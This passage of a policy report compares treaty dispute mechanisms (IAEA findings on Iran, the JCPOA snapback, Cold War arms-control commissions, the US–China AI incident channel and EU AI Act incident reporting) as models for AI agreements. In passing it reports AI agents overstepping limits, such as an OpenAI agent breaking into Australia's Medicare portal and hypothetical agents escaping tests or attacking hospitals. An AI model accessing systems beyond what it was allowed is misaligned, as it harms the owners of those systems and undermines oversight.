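The finding is also hard to arbitrate because it describes how confident the inspectors are, and two arbitrators could hardly order them to be more confident. The objection to leaving the finding to the Board is that its members are governments, which vote with their allies and rivals in mind, so an accused country gets no independent review before the Board reports it. Under paragraph 19, the country can only try to persuade the Board itself.

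No country appears to have used the arbitration clause. A smaller provision of the model agreement may be more useful to AI negotiators. A country can reject inspectors the IAEA proposes, but if repeated rejections impede inspections, the Director General can refer the matter to the Board. The 2025 AI draft could borrow this rule for a party that rejects every inspector.

### The Board and Iran

In 2006 the Board reported Iran to the Security Council for failing to cooperate with an investigation into undeclared nuclear activities. The Council ordered Iran to halt certain work and passed a series of sanctions resolutions when Iran did not comply (Arms Control Association, *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). Russia and China supported sanctions at the time.

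The Board next found Iran non-compliant on 12 June 2025, by 19 votes to three, with 11 abstentions. Inspectors had spent years asking about uranium traces at places Iran had never declared. According to Anews' *IAEA board passes resolution demanding information on Irans uranium stocks* (2026), the Board found that Iran had failed since 2019 to cooperate fully and on time.

Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States later joined. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors by the end of the month for their safety, and Iran suspended cooperation. Tehran Times' *IAEA board passes anti-Iran resolution despite objections* reports that Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, has since questioned whether the IAEA was providing political cover for attacks. Israel must have planned the attack for much longer than a day, so the Board's vote probably did not cause it. But governments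 that expect an air raid to follow a finding will be less willing to help the inspectors who supply the evidence.

The attacks also left the IAEA unable to verify much of Iran's stockpile. Before them, it calculated that Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent, which is fairly close to the 90 percent needed for a bomb. In a report of 13 November 2026, quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*, it said it could not conclude that Iran had diverted none of its declared material. This is the test in paragraph 19, and it applies regardless of who caused the lack of access, so a country could fail it because somebody else bombed its facilities.

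Iran makes roughly this argument. Its ambassador to the IAEA has said that safe access to the bombed sites is "materially impossible", and The New Indian Express' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026) reports its position that monitoring talks cannot go ahead under threat of attack. But IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi told the Security Council that Iran had also withheld access to undamaged facilities, apart from the Bushehr power plant, according to Anews' *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access* (2026).

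On 9 September 2026, almost 15 months after its finding, the Board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council. Russia, China and Niger voted against, and eight countries abstained. Russia and China can veto any Council response, so the Arms Control Association considers action unlikely. A similar report in 2006 led to sanctions within the year. The Board had the same powers then, but it depends on the Council for any serious penalty.

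### Sixty-five days from complaint to sanctions

The negotiators of the 2015 deal, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, tried to solve this problem in advance. Iran agreed to limit its nuclear work in return for sanctions relief. The other participants were China, France, Germany, Russia, Britain, the United States and the European Union. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231 (2015)* (2015) endorsed the deal and made the most important part of its penalty legally binding.

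A participant that thought another was breaking the deal could start the following clock:

1. **Days 1 to 15.** The Joint Commission, on which all eight participants sat, tried to resolve the issue.
2. **Days 16 to 30.** Any participant could refer it to the foreign ministers. Alongside the ministers or instead of them, either side of the dispute could ask for an Advisory Board, with one member from each side and one independent member. The Board had 15 days to give a non-binding opinion.
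3. **Days 31 to 35.** The Joint Commission considered the opinion and tried again.
4. **Day 35.** A complaining participant that was still dissatisfied, and thought the breach significant, could stop performing its own commitments, notify the Security Council, or do both.
5. **Days 36 to 65.** The Security Council had 30 days to pass a resolution that continued the sanctions relief. If it did not, the old sanctions returned.

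Nobody had to establish a breach. The Joint Commission normally worked by consensus, so Iran could prevent it from reaching a conclusion, but this did not help Iran because the deadlines still applied. The Commission and the ministers could extend their deadlines only by consensus, so the accuser had to agree to any delay. The accuser also judged for itself whether the matter was still unresolved. It did not have to go to the Council, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation points out, and it could withdraw the complaint if the two sides settled within the last 30 days.

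The last step reversed the effect of the veto. A Security Council resolution normally needs nine of 15 votes and no veto from a permanent member, so Russia alone could block new sanctions on Iran. Under Resolution 2231, however, the Council would vote on whether to *continue* the sanctions relief, and the sanctions would return unless that resolution passed. France could therefore bring them back by vetoing the resolution, and Russia could not use its own veto to stop them. If no member proposed a resolution within ten days, the Council's President had to, so Russia's allies could not prevent a vote by staying silent.

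Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, challenge inspections also go ahead by default, but 31 governments can together cancel one. Under the Iran deal, a single permanent member of the Security Council could stop sanctions relief from continuing, even if the other 14 members supported it. Britain, France or the United States could therefore both accuse Iran of a violation and ensure that sanctions returned.

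One serious drawback of the penalty was that using it could end the limits it was supposed to protect. Iran announced in advance, as the resolution records, that it would treat any return of sanctions as grounds to stop complying with the deal. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, a party that loses its rights must still meet its obligations.

The automatic penalty could also hurt only Iran. Iran had the same right to complain, but if it had notified the Council that the United States was breaking the deal, a failed vote would have brought back sanctions on Iran itself. When the United States left the deal in 2018, Iran's main remedy was to break the nuclear limits. A treaty that limits AI development in several countries would need a penalty that works against any of them.

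### Twenty-four days to open a disputed site

The deal had a separate procedure for places that Iran had not declared. If the IAEA suspected nuclear activity at such a place, it first had to explain its concern and ask Iran for clarification. If the answer was not good enough, the agency could request access, giving its reasons in writing. Iran could suggest another way to resolve the concern.

Iran and the IAEA had 14 days from the request for access to reach an agreement. If they could not, the Joint Commission had up to seven more days to advise on what Iran should do, and Iran then had three days to do it.

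*JCPOA Annex IV*, published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), allowed the Commission to decide these disputes with five votes instead of by consensus. The United States, Britain, France, Germany and the EU had exactly five votes, so they could outvote Iran, Russia and China. After the United States withdrew, the other four would have needed the support of China, Russia or Iran itself to reach five. An AI agreement that requires a fixed number of votes could have the same problem if a member left.

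Twenty-four days is a long warning, but enriched uranium leaves particles that are much harder to clean up than training logs are to delete. Inspectors spent years investigating the traces at Iran's undeclared sites.

If Iran still refused after the 24 days, the other participants' only option was to start the main dispute procedure, which could restore sanctions about three months after the IAEA's request. That delay might have been acceptable for uranium enrichment, where the deal's limits were meant to keep Iran far from being able to build a bomb.

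### Did the sanctions return?

On 28 August 2025, Britain, France and Germany notified the Security Council of significant non-performance by Iran. A resolution to continue sanctions relief failed on 19 September with only four of the nine votes it needed, so nobody had to use the reversed veto. The old sanctions returned on 27 September, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over ‘Snapback’ Sanctions*.

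Iran, Russia and China say that they did not. In their view the European notice was invalid, so the 30 days never began.

The United States had met a similar objection in August 2020, when it tried to trigger the mechanism. It had left the deal two years earlier but argued, correctly, that Resolution 2231 still listed it as a participant. Thirteen of the Council's 15 members, including Britain, France and Germany, rejected the notice, and the Council took no further action. Although no member could veto the return of sanctions, most members could still disregard the notice meant to trigger it.

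In 2025 the objection was partly about the Europeans' own conduct. Russia's representative argued that they had lost the right to complain through their "chronic violations" of the deal, and Iran says much the same. The Europeans had, for example, kept some sanctions they were due to lift in 2023 under the deal, though they said this was a response to Iranian breaches. Resolution 2231 requires only that the complaint come from a participant state that believes the problem is significant, so a state can complain even if it has broken the deal itself, though it is reasonable to doubt that a government can break an agreement and still enforce it against others.

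The other disputed point was whether the Europeans had completed the first 35 days. They opened the dispute procedure on 14 January 2020, and on 4 February the first discussion period became indefinite, as Iran Watch's *JCPOA Dispute Resolution Mechanism* shows. By August 2025, the period could be described either as having lasted more than five years or as never having finished.

The answer mattered because Resolution 2231 was due to expire on 18 October 2025. If the Europeans had needed to start again on 28 August, the 35 days would have run until 2 October and the Council's 30 days until 1 November, two weeks after the resolution was due to expire.

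The wording also supports the Europeans here. The resolution "encourages" participants to use the deal's own procedures, and under the deal the accuser is supposed to describe its good-faith efforts to exhaust them. Neither document says that an incomplete step voids the notice. Still, a government that read the two together could argue in good faith that the 35 days were a condition for valid notice.

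The expiry date makes compromise harder. Under paragraphs 8 and 9 of the resolution, all its provisions end after ten years and the Council stops considering the Iranian nuclear issue, unless the old sanctions have already returned. If the notice was valid, the sanctions are in force with no end date, but if it was invalid, they ended permanently on 18 October 2025, along with the Council's consideration of the issue.

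The resolution does not specify who decides whether a notice is valid. The UN General Assembly could ask the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion, but Russia and China would not have to accept it.

### Sanctions without a committee

Council members have since disputed the mechanism's validity at almost every step. In March 2026, Russia and China objected to holding a meeting on Iran. They lost by 11 votes to two, with Pakistan and Somalia abstaining, and the agenda for Grossi's appearance on 27 October passed by the same margin. Both votes were procedural, so the veto did not apply.

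The veto does apply to much of what makes sanctions work. On 17 September 2026, 11 members again voted in favour, this time to extend the mandate of the experts who monitor the sanctions, and Russia and China vetoed the resolution. *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (The National, 2026) cites diplomats who say the two countries had already rejected eight candidates for the panel. The committee that should supervise the sanctions had no chair and could not work. The dispute also spread to committees unrelated to Iran. *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock* (Massoud, 2026) reports that by August the Council had gone a record eight months without agreeing who would lead its committees in 2026.

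The drafters had reversed the effect of the veto on the decision to restore sanctions, but kept the ordinary rules for appointing a chair and renewing the experts' mandate. Britain insists that the sanctions themselves still bind every UN member. JNS's *Waltz blasts Russia, China for killing Iran snapback sanctions panel* reports that the United States says it will form its own monitoring panel and invite other countries to join. Such a panel could collect evidence, but Russia and China are unlikely to treat it as impartial.

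The disagreement affects whether a reported arms transfer broke UN sanctions on Iran. The American ambassador to the UN, Mike Waltz, says that Iran has exported arms to Russia and that Russia sent Iran fighter aircraft in late 2025. Supplying those aircraft probably broke the sanctions if they are in force, but not otherwise.

The sanctions have not brought the inspectors back, though they did not cause the loss of access, since Iran had stopped cooperating before the Europeans sent their notice. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that when the Board met on 19 November 2026, the only inspections in the previous quarter had been at Bushehr. The Europeans had also used up their strongest threat. In a letter of 2 December, Iran argued that the UN Secretary-General no longer had any mandate even to report on the resolution (Tehran Times, *Iran rejects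 UN Sec. Gen.’s report on expired resolution 2231*, 2026).

Because the penalty was automatic, governments that accept the notice as valid now have a legal duty to apply the sanctions. The September 2026 veto suggests that an ordinary vote would have imposed none. But making the penalty automatic also moved the dispute from what Iran had done to whether the Europeans had started the procedure correctly. An accused government has good reason to contest the procedure, because if it wins, nobody has to consider the evidence against it.

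An AI agreement with an automatic penalty, such as a ban on chip exports to the accused country, would invite the same argument. Its drafters should therefore specify whether a state that has left or broken the agreement can still complain, and whether skipping an earlier step voids a complaint. They should also name a body that can rule on these objections by majority vote within a few days, and say that a complaint counts as valid until the body rules. Finally, the penalty needs monitoring staff whose work does not depend on a fresh vote. If the committee's chair rotated automatically and the experts' mandate continued until a majority ended it, two governments could not leave the penalty unmonitored.

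## The United States–China AI incident channel and earlier arms-control commissions

The United States and China each described their arrangement for AI incidents in one sentence of their summaries of President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, whereas the Iran deal set out its dispute procedure almost day by day.

### What the two governments agreed

The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American summary, a White House fact sheet. The Chinese text appears in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The two match closely, except in what they call the technology:

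| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Communication channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The White House also said that the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". According to its *Fact Sheet* (2026), President Trump prefers this term because he thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake, and he signed an executive order on 29 September to replace the older term. China has not confirmed that Xi agreed. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording.

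For now the two names refer to the same technology. But most researchers use "superintelligence" for AI far beyond human ability, as the MIRI draft does. If a later American government returned to that meaning, it could argue that a break-in by an ordinary AI agent was not an "SI incident" and that it had never promised to report such break-ins.

In November 2023, the United States and China agreed to hold talks on AI, and they met in Geneva six months later. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the results modest. In May 2026, during Trump's visit to Beijing, the two leaders agreed to try again, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). China's Ministry of Commerce says that the first session took place during trade talks in New York and Washington between 20 and 23 September.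 According to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, the ministry said the dialogue is part of the two countries' trade consultations, which Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent lead.

### What neither text defines

Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted at once that nobody had explained which incidents would go through the channel or what the two sides would tell each other. The published texts leave at least five things open:

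- **What counts as an incident.** The term could cover only accidents, or also deliberate attacks and dangerous test results that harmed nobody.
- **How serious an incident must be.** Neither text gives a threshold, such as a number of affected computers or an amount of damage.
- **Which office is in charge.** The trade negotiators run the dialogue, but neither text says who operates the channel or who would pick up a message at night.
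- **Whether the other side must answer.** Neither text sets a deadline for a reply, or requires one.
- **What happens if the other side denies the claim.** Neither text provides for an investigation, a meeting or an outside opinion.

The duty to answer matters because China has refused American calls before. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, China declined the US defence secretary's request to speak to his Chinese counterpart, although the equipment for the call was working.

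Equipment could also fail. The Institute for Security and Technology, a Californian research group, has proposed a system called CATALINK, through which the leaders of nuclear powers could exchange short messages even if ordinary networks broke down. An AI incident channel may need something similar, since the incident could itself be an attack on communication networks.

### How analysts would fill the gaps

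Paul Triolo, who advises on Chinese technology policy at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, that one likely trigger for using the channel was an AI agent getting into websites or other internet resources in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that he expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

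Triolo's threshold is much lower than Chan's. If the breach of Australia's Medicare portal had happened in China, it would have met Triolo's test but probably not Chan's. A low threshold would produce many messages, given that OpenAI alone notified more than 100 organisations after its search for break-ins. A high threshold would require a government to know how serious an incident was before reporting it, but the first accounts of the Hugging Face attack greatly understated its size. The two sides could avoid this choice by having technical staff exchange notices about small incidents and alerting ministers only to serious ones.

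Triolo also said that both governments would first have to require their large AI companies to report serious incidents to them. This seems right, because a government can only pass on what it knows. OpenAI took almost eight weeks to discover what its agent had done in Australia. If Washington said nothing for that long about a break-in in China, Beijing might conclude that US officials had hidden the incident, when none of them had heard of it.

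Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguishes accidents or unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. A channel is more useful for accidents, since a government that ordered an attack is unlikely to announce it. But the affected country can't easily tell the two apart, so it may need to check a claim that an AI agent escaped from a test by mistake. Sisson thinks that news of an incident in nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders, which is another reason to ask whether trade negotiators are the right people to receive it.

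Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most that current relations between the two governments allow. The United States leads in AI, while China is near enough to believe it can catch up, so neither has much reason to show the other its work. He still thinks talking could help each side understand the risks and build some confidence. The analysts cited in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) were a little more hopeful, because the summit produced working groups that might stop disputes from escalating.

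### From Washington to Shenzhen

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent described plans for a direct channel for the United States and China to alert each other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This description adds the word "serious" to the wording of the September texts without defining it. Bessent also expected the two countries to share good practice in testing advanced models before release. He said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", but warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries.

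The next step was a planned meeting between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen, around the Asia-Pacific summit of 18 and 19 November. Sisson expected no breakthrough there, and Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thought the most realistic goal was a conversation about how each country sees the risks. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that Bessent had earlier mentioned a more ambitious agenda, including protocols for agents that nobody can control and for the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups. A protocol for uncontrollable agents would have to specify who calls whom, and would fill some of the gaps in the September texts.

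The channel is unlikely to create an international body that rules on disputed claims. Before the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is", and said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had told the UN Security Council a year earlier that the United States rejected centralised control of AI by international bodies. Trump claimed that China also wanted to leave the technology alone, but Xi said at the White House that AI must always remain under human control, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). China's foreign ministry wants the UN to have a central role in governing AI.

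These positions allow for a body made up of only the two countries, since it would give outsiders no power over either. Washington and Moscow used such bodies for about fifty years.

### Why a channel is not a commission

A channel carries a warning from one government to another, while a commission is a standing body in which officials from both governments work on a disagreement, often over several meetings. Suppose China reports that an American company's agent has broken into a Chinese port's computers, and the United States replies that criminals were using a stolen copy of the model. The channel's role ends once both messages have arrived. If there were a commission, engineers from both sides would then meet to compare logs.

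The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and in 1987 agreed to open Nuclear Risk Reduction Centres, which send treaty notices such as the date of a missile launch. They had a separate body for disputes, the Standing Consultative Commission, which they created in 1972 along with the first treaties limiting nuclear missiles and missile defences.

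Each country sent a commissioner, a deputy and a team of advisers to Geneva at least twice a year. They could discuss questions about compliance and "ambiguous" situations, in which one side could not tell what it had observed. There was no judge or vote, so both sides had to agree to every result. Neither side could publish the proceedings without the other's consent.

The secrecy helped in the early years. In 1975 the Americans complained that the Soviets were using an air-defence radar to track long-range missiles in flight, possibly to test a forbidden missile defence. The activity soon stopped, and Moscow never had to admit anything in public. In 1976 the Soviets volunteered that they had missed a deadline for dismantling 41 old missile launchers, and then finished the work. Soviet complaints also led the Americans to change their practice of covering some missile silos with shelters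 during construction, because it made the silos harder to watch from space.

Triolo says the AI channel's durability depends on how it protects sensitive information, which suggests that an AI commission would need a similar rule. A developer might let the other country's experts see the logs of one incident if it trusted them to keep the logs confidential. But secrecy could leave third countries unaware of risks to them. If Chinese and American officials privately agreed that a certain model tended to attack hospital networks, hospitals in Brazil would need to know.

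The Soviet–American commission also had treaty limits to apply, whereas the United States and China have accepted no limits on AI. The US–China channel could still handle incidents without such limits. Under another 1972 agreement, on incidents at sea, the American and Soviet navies exchanged information about collisions and near misses and met each year to review them.

The United States and China have had a similar arrangement for their navies and air forces since 1998. In August 2022 China cancelled a round of these talks because the Speaker of the US House of Representatives had visited Taiwan. The AI dialogue is at greater risk of being cancelled over an unrelated dispute because it is part of the trade talks. The two countries' trade truce was due to expire on 10 November 2026, and they extended it by only two months.

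### The Krasnoyarsk radar

The commission's hardest case concerned a large radar that everybody could see. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which restricted defences against nuclear missiles, allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory and facing outwards. This was because a large radar in the interior could also guide interceptors and so help to defend the whole country.

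In 1983 American satellites photographed a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. It stood about 750 km from the nearest border and faced north-east, across thousands of kilometres of Soviet territory. The Americans raised it in the commission that year. The Soviets replied that it would track satellites. The treaty allowed radars for that purpose anywhere.

The two sides agreed on the radar's location and size but disagreed about its purpose. The Americans had good evidence, because the radar looked almost the same as others that the Soviets acknowledged were for early warning. But the commission could not decide the question unless both sides agreed, and in January 1984 President Ronald Reagan took the accusation to Congress and the public.

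The Soviet Union responded that American plans to modernise early-warning radars in Greenland and England broke the same treaty. In 1985 it offered to stop work at Krasnoyarsk if the United States dropped these plans, but the United States refused. The Soviet complaint had some basis, since neither Greenland nor England is on the edge of American territory. However, the treaty had allowed the older radars at both sites, and the two governments disagreed on how far a country could upgrade them.

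In September 1987 the Soviets let a group of American congressmen tour the unfinished radar building. The visitors saw poor workmanship and doubted that the radar could guide interceptors, but the visit did not change the American government's view, because it objected to the radar's location, which nobody disputed. The Soviets halted construction a month later.

In 1988 the Americans said they might declare the radar a material breach, and they made its removal a condition for a new agreement on long-range weapons. In September 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, promised to dismantle it without conditions. The following month he told the Soviet parliament that the radar had been a plain violation of the treaty and that the country's leaders had needed time to learn the whole truth about it.

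That last remark may have been partly an excuse, because the previous leadership had approved the project. But it points to a problem an AI commission would often face, since a government that denies a claim may be repeating what its military or a company has told it. Private talks give the government time to check, and in this case they also gave a new leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, a chance to drop a position he had inherited.

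It took six years, however, and American patience and Gorbachev's wish for better relations probably changed the outcome, rather than anything the commissioners did in Geneva. The United States stayed in the treaty throughout the dispute and left in 2002 because it wanted to build missile defences.

### The 9M729 missile

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. It created the Special Verification Commission to handle disputes and allowed inspections for 13 years. The inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty specified, because both countries had long since destroyed their declared missiles.

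In 2013 American officials told Russia that they suspected it of testing a banned cruise missile. They made the accusation public in 2014 but did not name the missile. Russia said it did not know which missile they meant and asked for details. American officials replied that they had privately given Russia enough information to identify it, and that saying more would expose their sources. The commission first met over the dispute in November 2016, more than three years after the complaint and 13 years after its previous meeting.

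In late 2017 the United States identified the missile as the 9M729. Russia then acknowledged that the missile existed but said its maximum range was 480 km, just under the limit.

Dan Coats, the American director of national intelligence, explained a year later how he thought Russia had concealed the violation. The treaty allowed a country to test a missile meant for ships or aircraft from a fixed launcher on land, at any range. According to Coats, Russia first fired the 9M729 from a fixed launcher to well over 500 km, and then fired it from a mobile launcher to less than 500 km. Each test could look legal by itself, but together they showed that Russia had a mobile missile with a forbidden range.

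In January 2019 Russia displayed the missile's container and launcher to foreign military attachés near Moscow. The United States and its main allies stayed away, arguing that a static display could not show the missile's range. They were right, though they might have learned something by asking questions. Visitors touring a data centre would learn equally little about training, so an AI commission would need a right to see records, which the INF Treaty's commission lacked.

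Russia again had counterclaims. The most serious was that American Mk 41 missile-defence launchers in Romania could also fire banned cruise missiles. The United States said that the launchers were configured only for interceptors. Some arms-control specialists urged it to offer an inspection of the launchers in exchange for an inspection of the 9M729, but the two governments never agreed to one.

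On 2 February 2019 the United States gave the six months' notice the treaty required for withdrawal, and the treaty ended on 2 August. Sixteen days later the United States tested a land-based cruise missile from an Mk 41 launcher. The missile flew more than 500 km, but the United States said the launcher was set up differently from those in Romania.

The American evidence seems to have been strong, since NATO's other members accepted the finding even though some of them badly wanted to keep the treaty. But Washington had another reason to leave. China had never joined the treaty and had built many missiles in the forbidden range, and American officials said openly that this put the United States at a disadvantage. An accused state gains little by admitting a violation if its accuser also wants to be free of the limit. This dispute also lasted six years from the first complaint, but this time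 Russia kept the missile and the limit ended.

### Suspending New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, took effect in 2011. It allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads and 18 inspections a year. Its Bilateral Consultative Commission handled disputes confidentially.

One of these disputes was a technical disagreement about how to count weapons, the kind a commission exists to settle. The United States had altered 56 submarine missile tubes and 41 bombers so that they could no longer carry nuclear weapons, and it removed them from its total. From 2018, Russia complained that it could not confirm that the changes were irreversible. If the altered tubes and bombers still counted, the United States was over the limit. The United States answered that it had followed the treaty's procedures.

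Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic. In August 2022 Russia refused to let them resume, arguing that Western sanctions and travel restrictions kept its own inspectors from working in the United States. The commission was due to meet in Cairo that November, but Russia called it off at the last moment. On 31 January 2023 the United States declared that Russia was not complying, citing its refusal to allow inspections and its refusal to meet.

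Three weeks later President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation. He and his foreign ministry cited American support for Ukraine, Ukrainian attacks on a Russian bomber base and the old complaint about the altered submarines and bombers. The ministry now called those alterations a material breach by the United States. Russia promised to respect the numerical limits. The United States called the suspension legally invalid because the treaty provided for withdrawal but not suspension, and later withheld its own data in response.

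Russia suspended New START without first getting anyone to confirm the breach it alleged. The suspension let it avoid both the inspections it was accused of blocking and the commission where it would have had to explain itself. The Vienna Convention's waiting period and conciliation would have delayed the suspension, but the Convention did not apply as a treaty because the United States has never ratified it. For the same reason, it would not apply to an AI treaty between the United States and China. The two countries would have to write their own rule on suspension, which could, for instance, require a party to bring its complaint to the commission and wait 60 days for an answer before it stops meeting its obligations.

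New START expired in February 2026 without a successor. At the September summit, Trump called for three-way arms control talks with Russia and China, according to Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026).

A separate 1988 agreement, in which the United States and the Soviet Union promised to warn each other before launching long-range ballistic missiles, outlasted the suspension. Russia said in 2023 that it would keep giving these warnings. They take little effort, and each side fears that the other will mistake a launch for an attack, so neither could gain much by stopping them. The AI incident channel could last for similar reasons if it had its own agreement, separate from the trade talks and from any limits on AI that the United States and China may later accept.

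## Codes for developers, from the EU code of practice to voluntary accords

Governments often rely on developers to learn about AI incidents, so several codes ask developers to report on themselves. Disputes then arise between a developer and whoever reads its report. Of the codes discussed here, only the European Union's has a regulator and fines behind it.

The EU's 2024 AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk", roughly the most capable models on the EU market. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Article 55 requires developers of these models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, part of the European Commission.

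The Act does not give that delay in days, but a voluntary code of practice does. Independent experts drafted the code, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Its *Safety & Security Chapter* covers dangerous models, and the chapter's chairs assumed that its duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

### What a developer has to report

Under the Act, a serious incident is a failure of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to at least one of four results: a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The code applies the same list to models, and its Commitment 9 sets deadlines for the first report:

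| What happened | Days to report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) | 5 |
| Death of a person | 10 |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights rules | 15 |

The reporting period starts when the developer learns that its model was involved. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough.

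The developer then has to update the AI Office every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and send a final report within 60 days of its resolution. According to the summary in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), the reports must contain details including a timeline, the harm, the people affected, the model's role and the root cause. Developers also have to look for incidents in press reports and research papers, and give users and other outsiders a way to report them.

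The updates let a developer report early and correct mistakes later. Under the code, OpenAI could have made its correction about credentials in the Medicare case as an ordinary update.

OpenAI had documented the Medicare breach by 12 August 2026 and emailed Services Australia on 10 September. If the victim had been a European health agency and the breach had counted as serious, the five-day deadline would have passed on 17 August at the latest, more than three weeks before the email.

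However, the incident might not have counted as serious. The Act defines a serious incident by four results, which do not include a cybersecurity breach, although the code sets a five-day deadline for reporting one. An agent that opens non-public files and damages nothing may not have caused any of the four. A developer could argue that the deadline applies only to breaches that cause one of these results, while the AI Office could reply that the deadline would be almost pointless if it excluded ordinary break-ins. The law firm Latham & Watkins lists the criteria for reporting serious incidents among the questions the code leaves unanswered.

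### From an alert to the EU courts

Suppose the AI Office suspects that a developer's report understates what its agents did. The AI Act provides these steps, though the Commission can skip some of them:

1. **Alert (Article 90).** A scientific panel of 60 independent experts can warn the AI Office that a model poses a concrete risk in the EU. An alert needs a simple majority and must give reasons, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*.
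2. **Information request.** *Article 91* lets the Commission demand documents and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer first. The request must state its purpose, a deadline and the possible fines for a false or incomplete answer. A third of the panel's members can also ask for a request, but the AI Office may refuse.
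3. **Evaluation.** Under *Article 92*, the Commission can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that it can do so if the information it received was insufficient, or if the panel has issued an alert about systemic risks.
4. **Measures.** *Article 93* lets the Commission require the developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model's sale, or withdraw or recall it. The developer can offer commitments instead, which the Commission can make binding.
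5. **Hearing (Article 94).** The developer normally has at least ten working days to comment before the Commission orders a measure. In an urgent case, the hearing can come afterwards.
6. **Fine (Article 101).** The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It has to show that the developer acted intentionally or negligently.
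7. **Court review.** The developer can challenge the decision in the EU's General Court and appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. The judges can cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

Under the European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, the Commission can demand as much access to a model as the developer's own employees have, including its source code and weights. It can also make the developer switch off any logging that would reveal what the evaluators did. The developer can object to an expert who lacks independence, but the Commission decides whether to replace them. By contrast, the 2025 MIRI draft would let an inspected party reject one inspector after another.

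Before the Commission imposes a fine, it gives the developer access to the file and at least 21 days to respond to its preliminary findings. Outside lawyers and technical experts can read confidential documents that the developer's staff are not allowed to see. The same arrangement could work well in an AI treaty, because an accused party could test the evidence against it without learning another company's secrets.

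The Commission acts by a majority of its 27 members, and the accused developer has no veto. The developer can delay a decision only by using its procedural rights or persuading a court to suspend it. But the Commission has no deadline for acting, apart from a five-year limit on fines. If it does nothing, the developer's account stands and the model stays on sale. In an urgent case, the Commission can use a provisional finding to keep a model off the market before opening proceedings.

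The evaluation power is also of limited use in an incident dispute. Experts with full access to a model can establish what it is able to do now, but to establish what copies of it did during a past incident they need old logs, which the Commission has to request from the developer. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes powers to interview people and inspect premises, but only for certain AI systems, not for general-purpose models as such. If a developer claims that it did not keep the logs, the Commission may struggle to show otherwise. The code's request that developers record relevant information before an incident partly addresses this problem.

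A company that builds a product on someone else's model can lodge a formal complaint against the model's developer, and the Commission must hear from the company before closing any resulting case. A company whose servers an agent broke into has no such right unless it also builds on the model. It can still use the AI Office's general complaint tool, and employees can use a separate whistleblower tool. A foreign government has no formal role, so Australia could not have made the Commission examine the Medicare breach.

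### What a signature changes

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the whole EU code of practice in 2025. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused to sign any of it. All of them have to obey the AI Act, but signing the code changes what they would argue about in a dispute.

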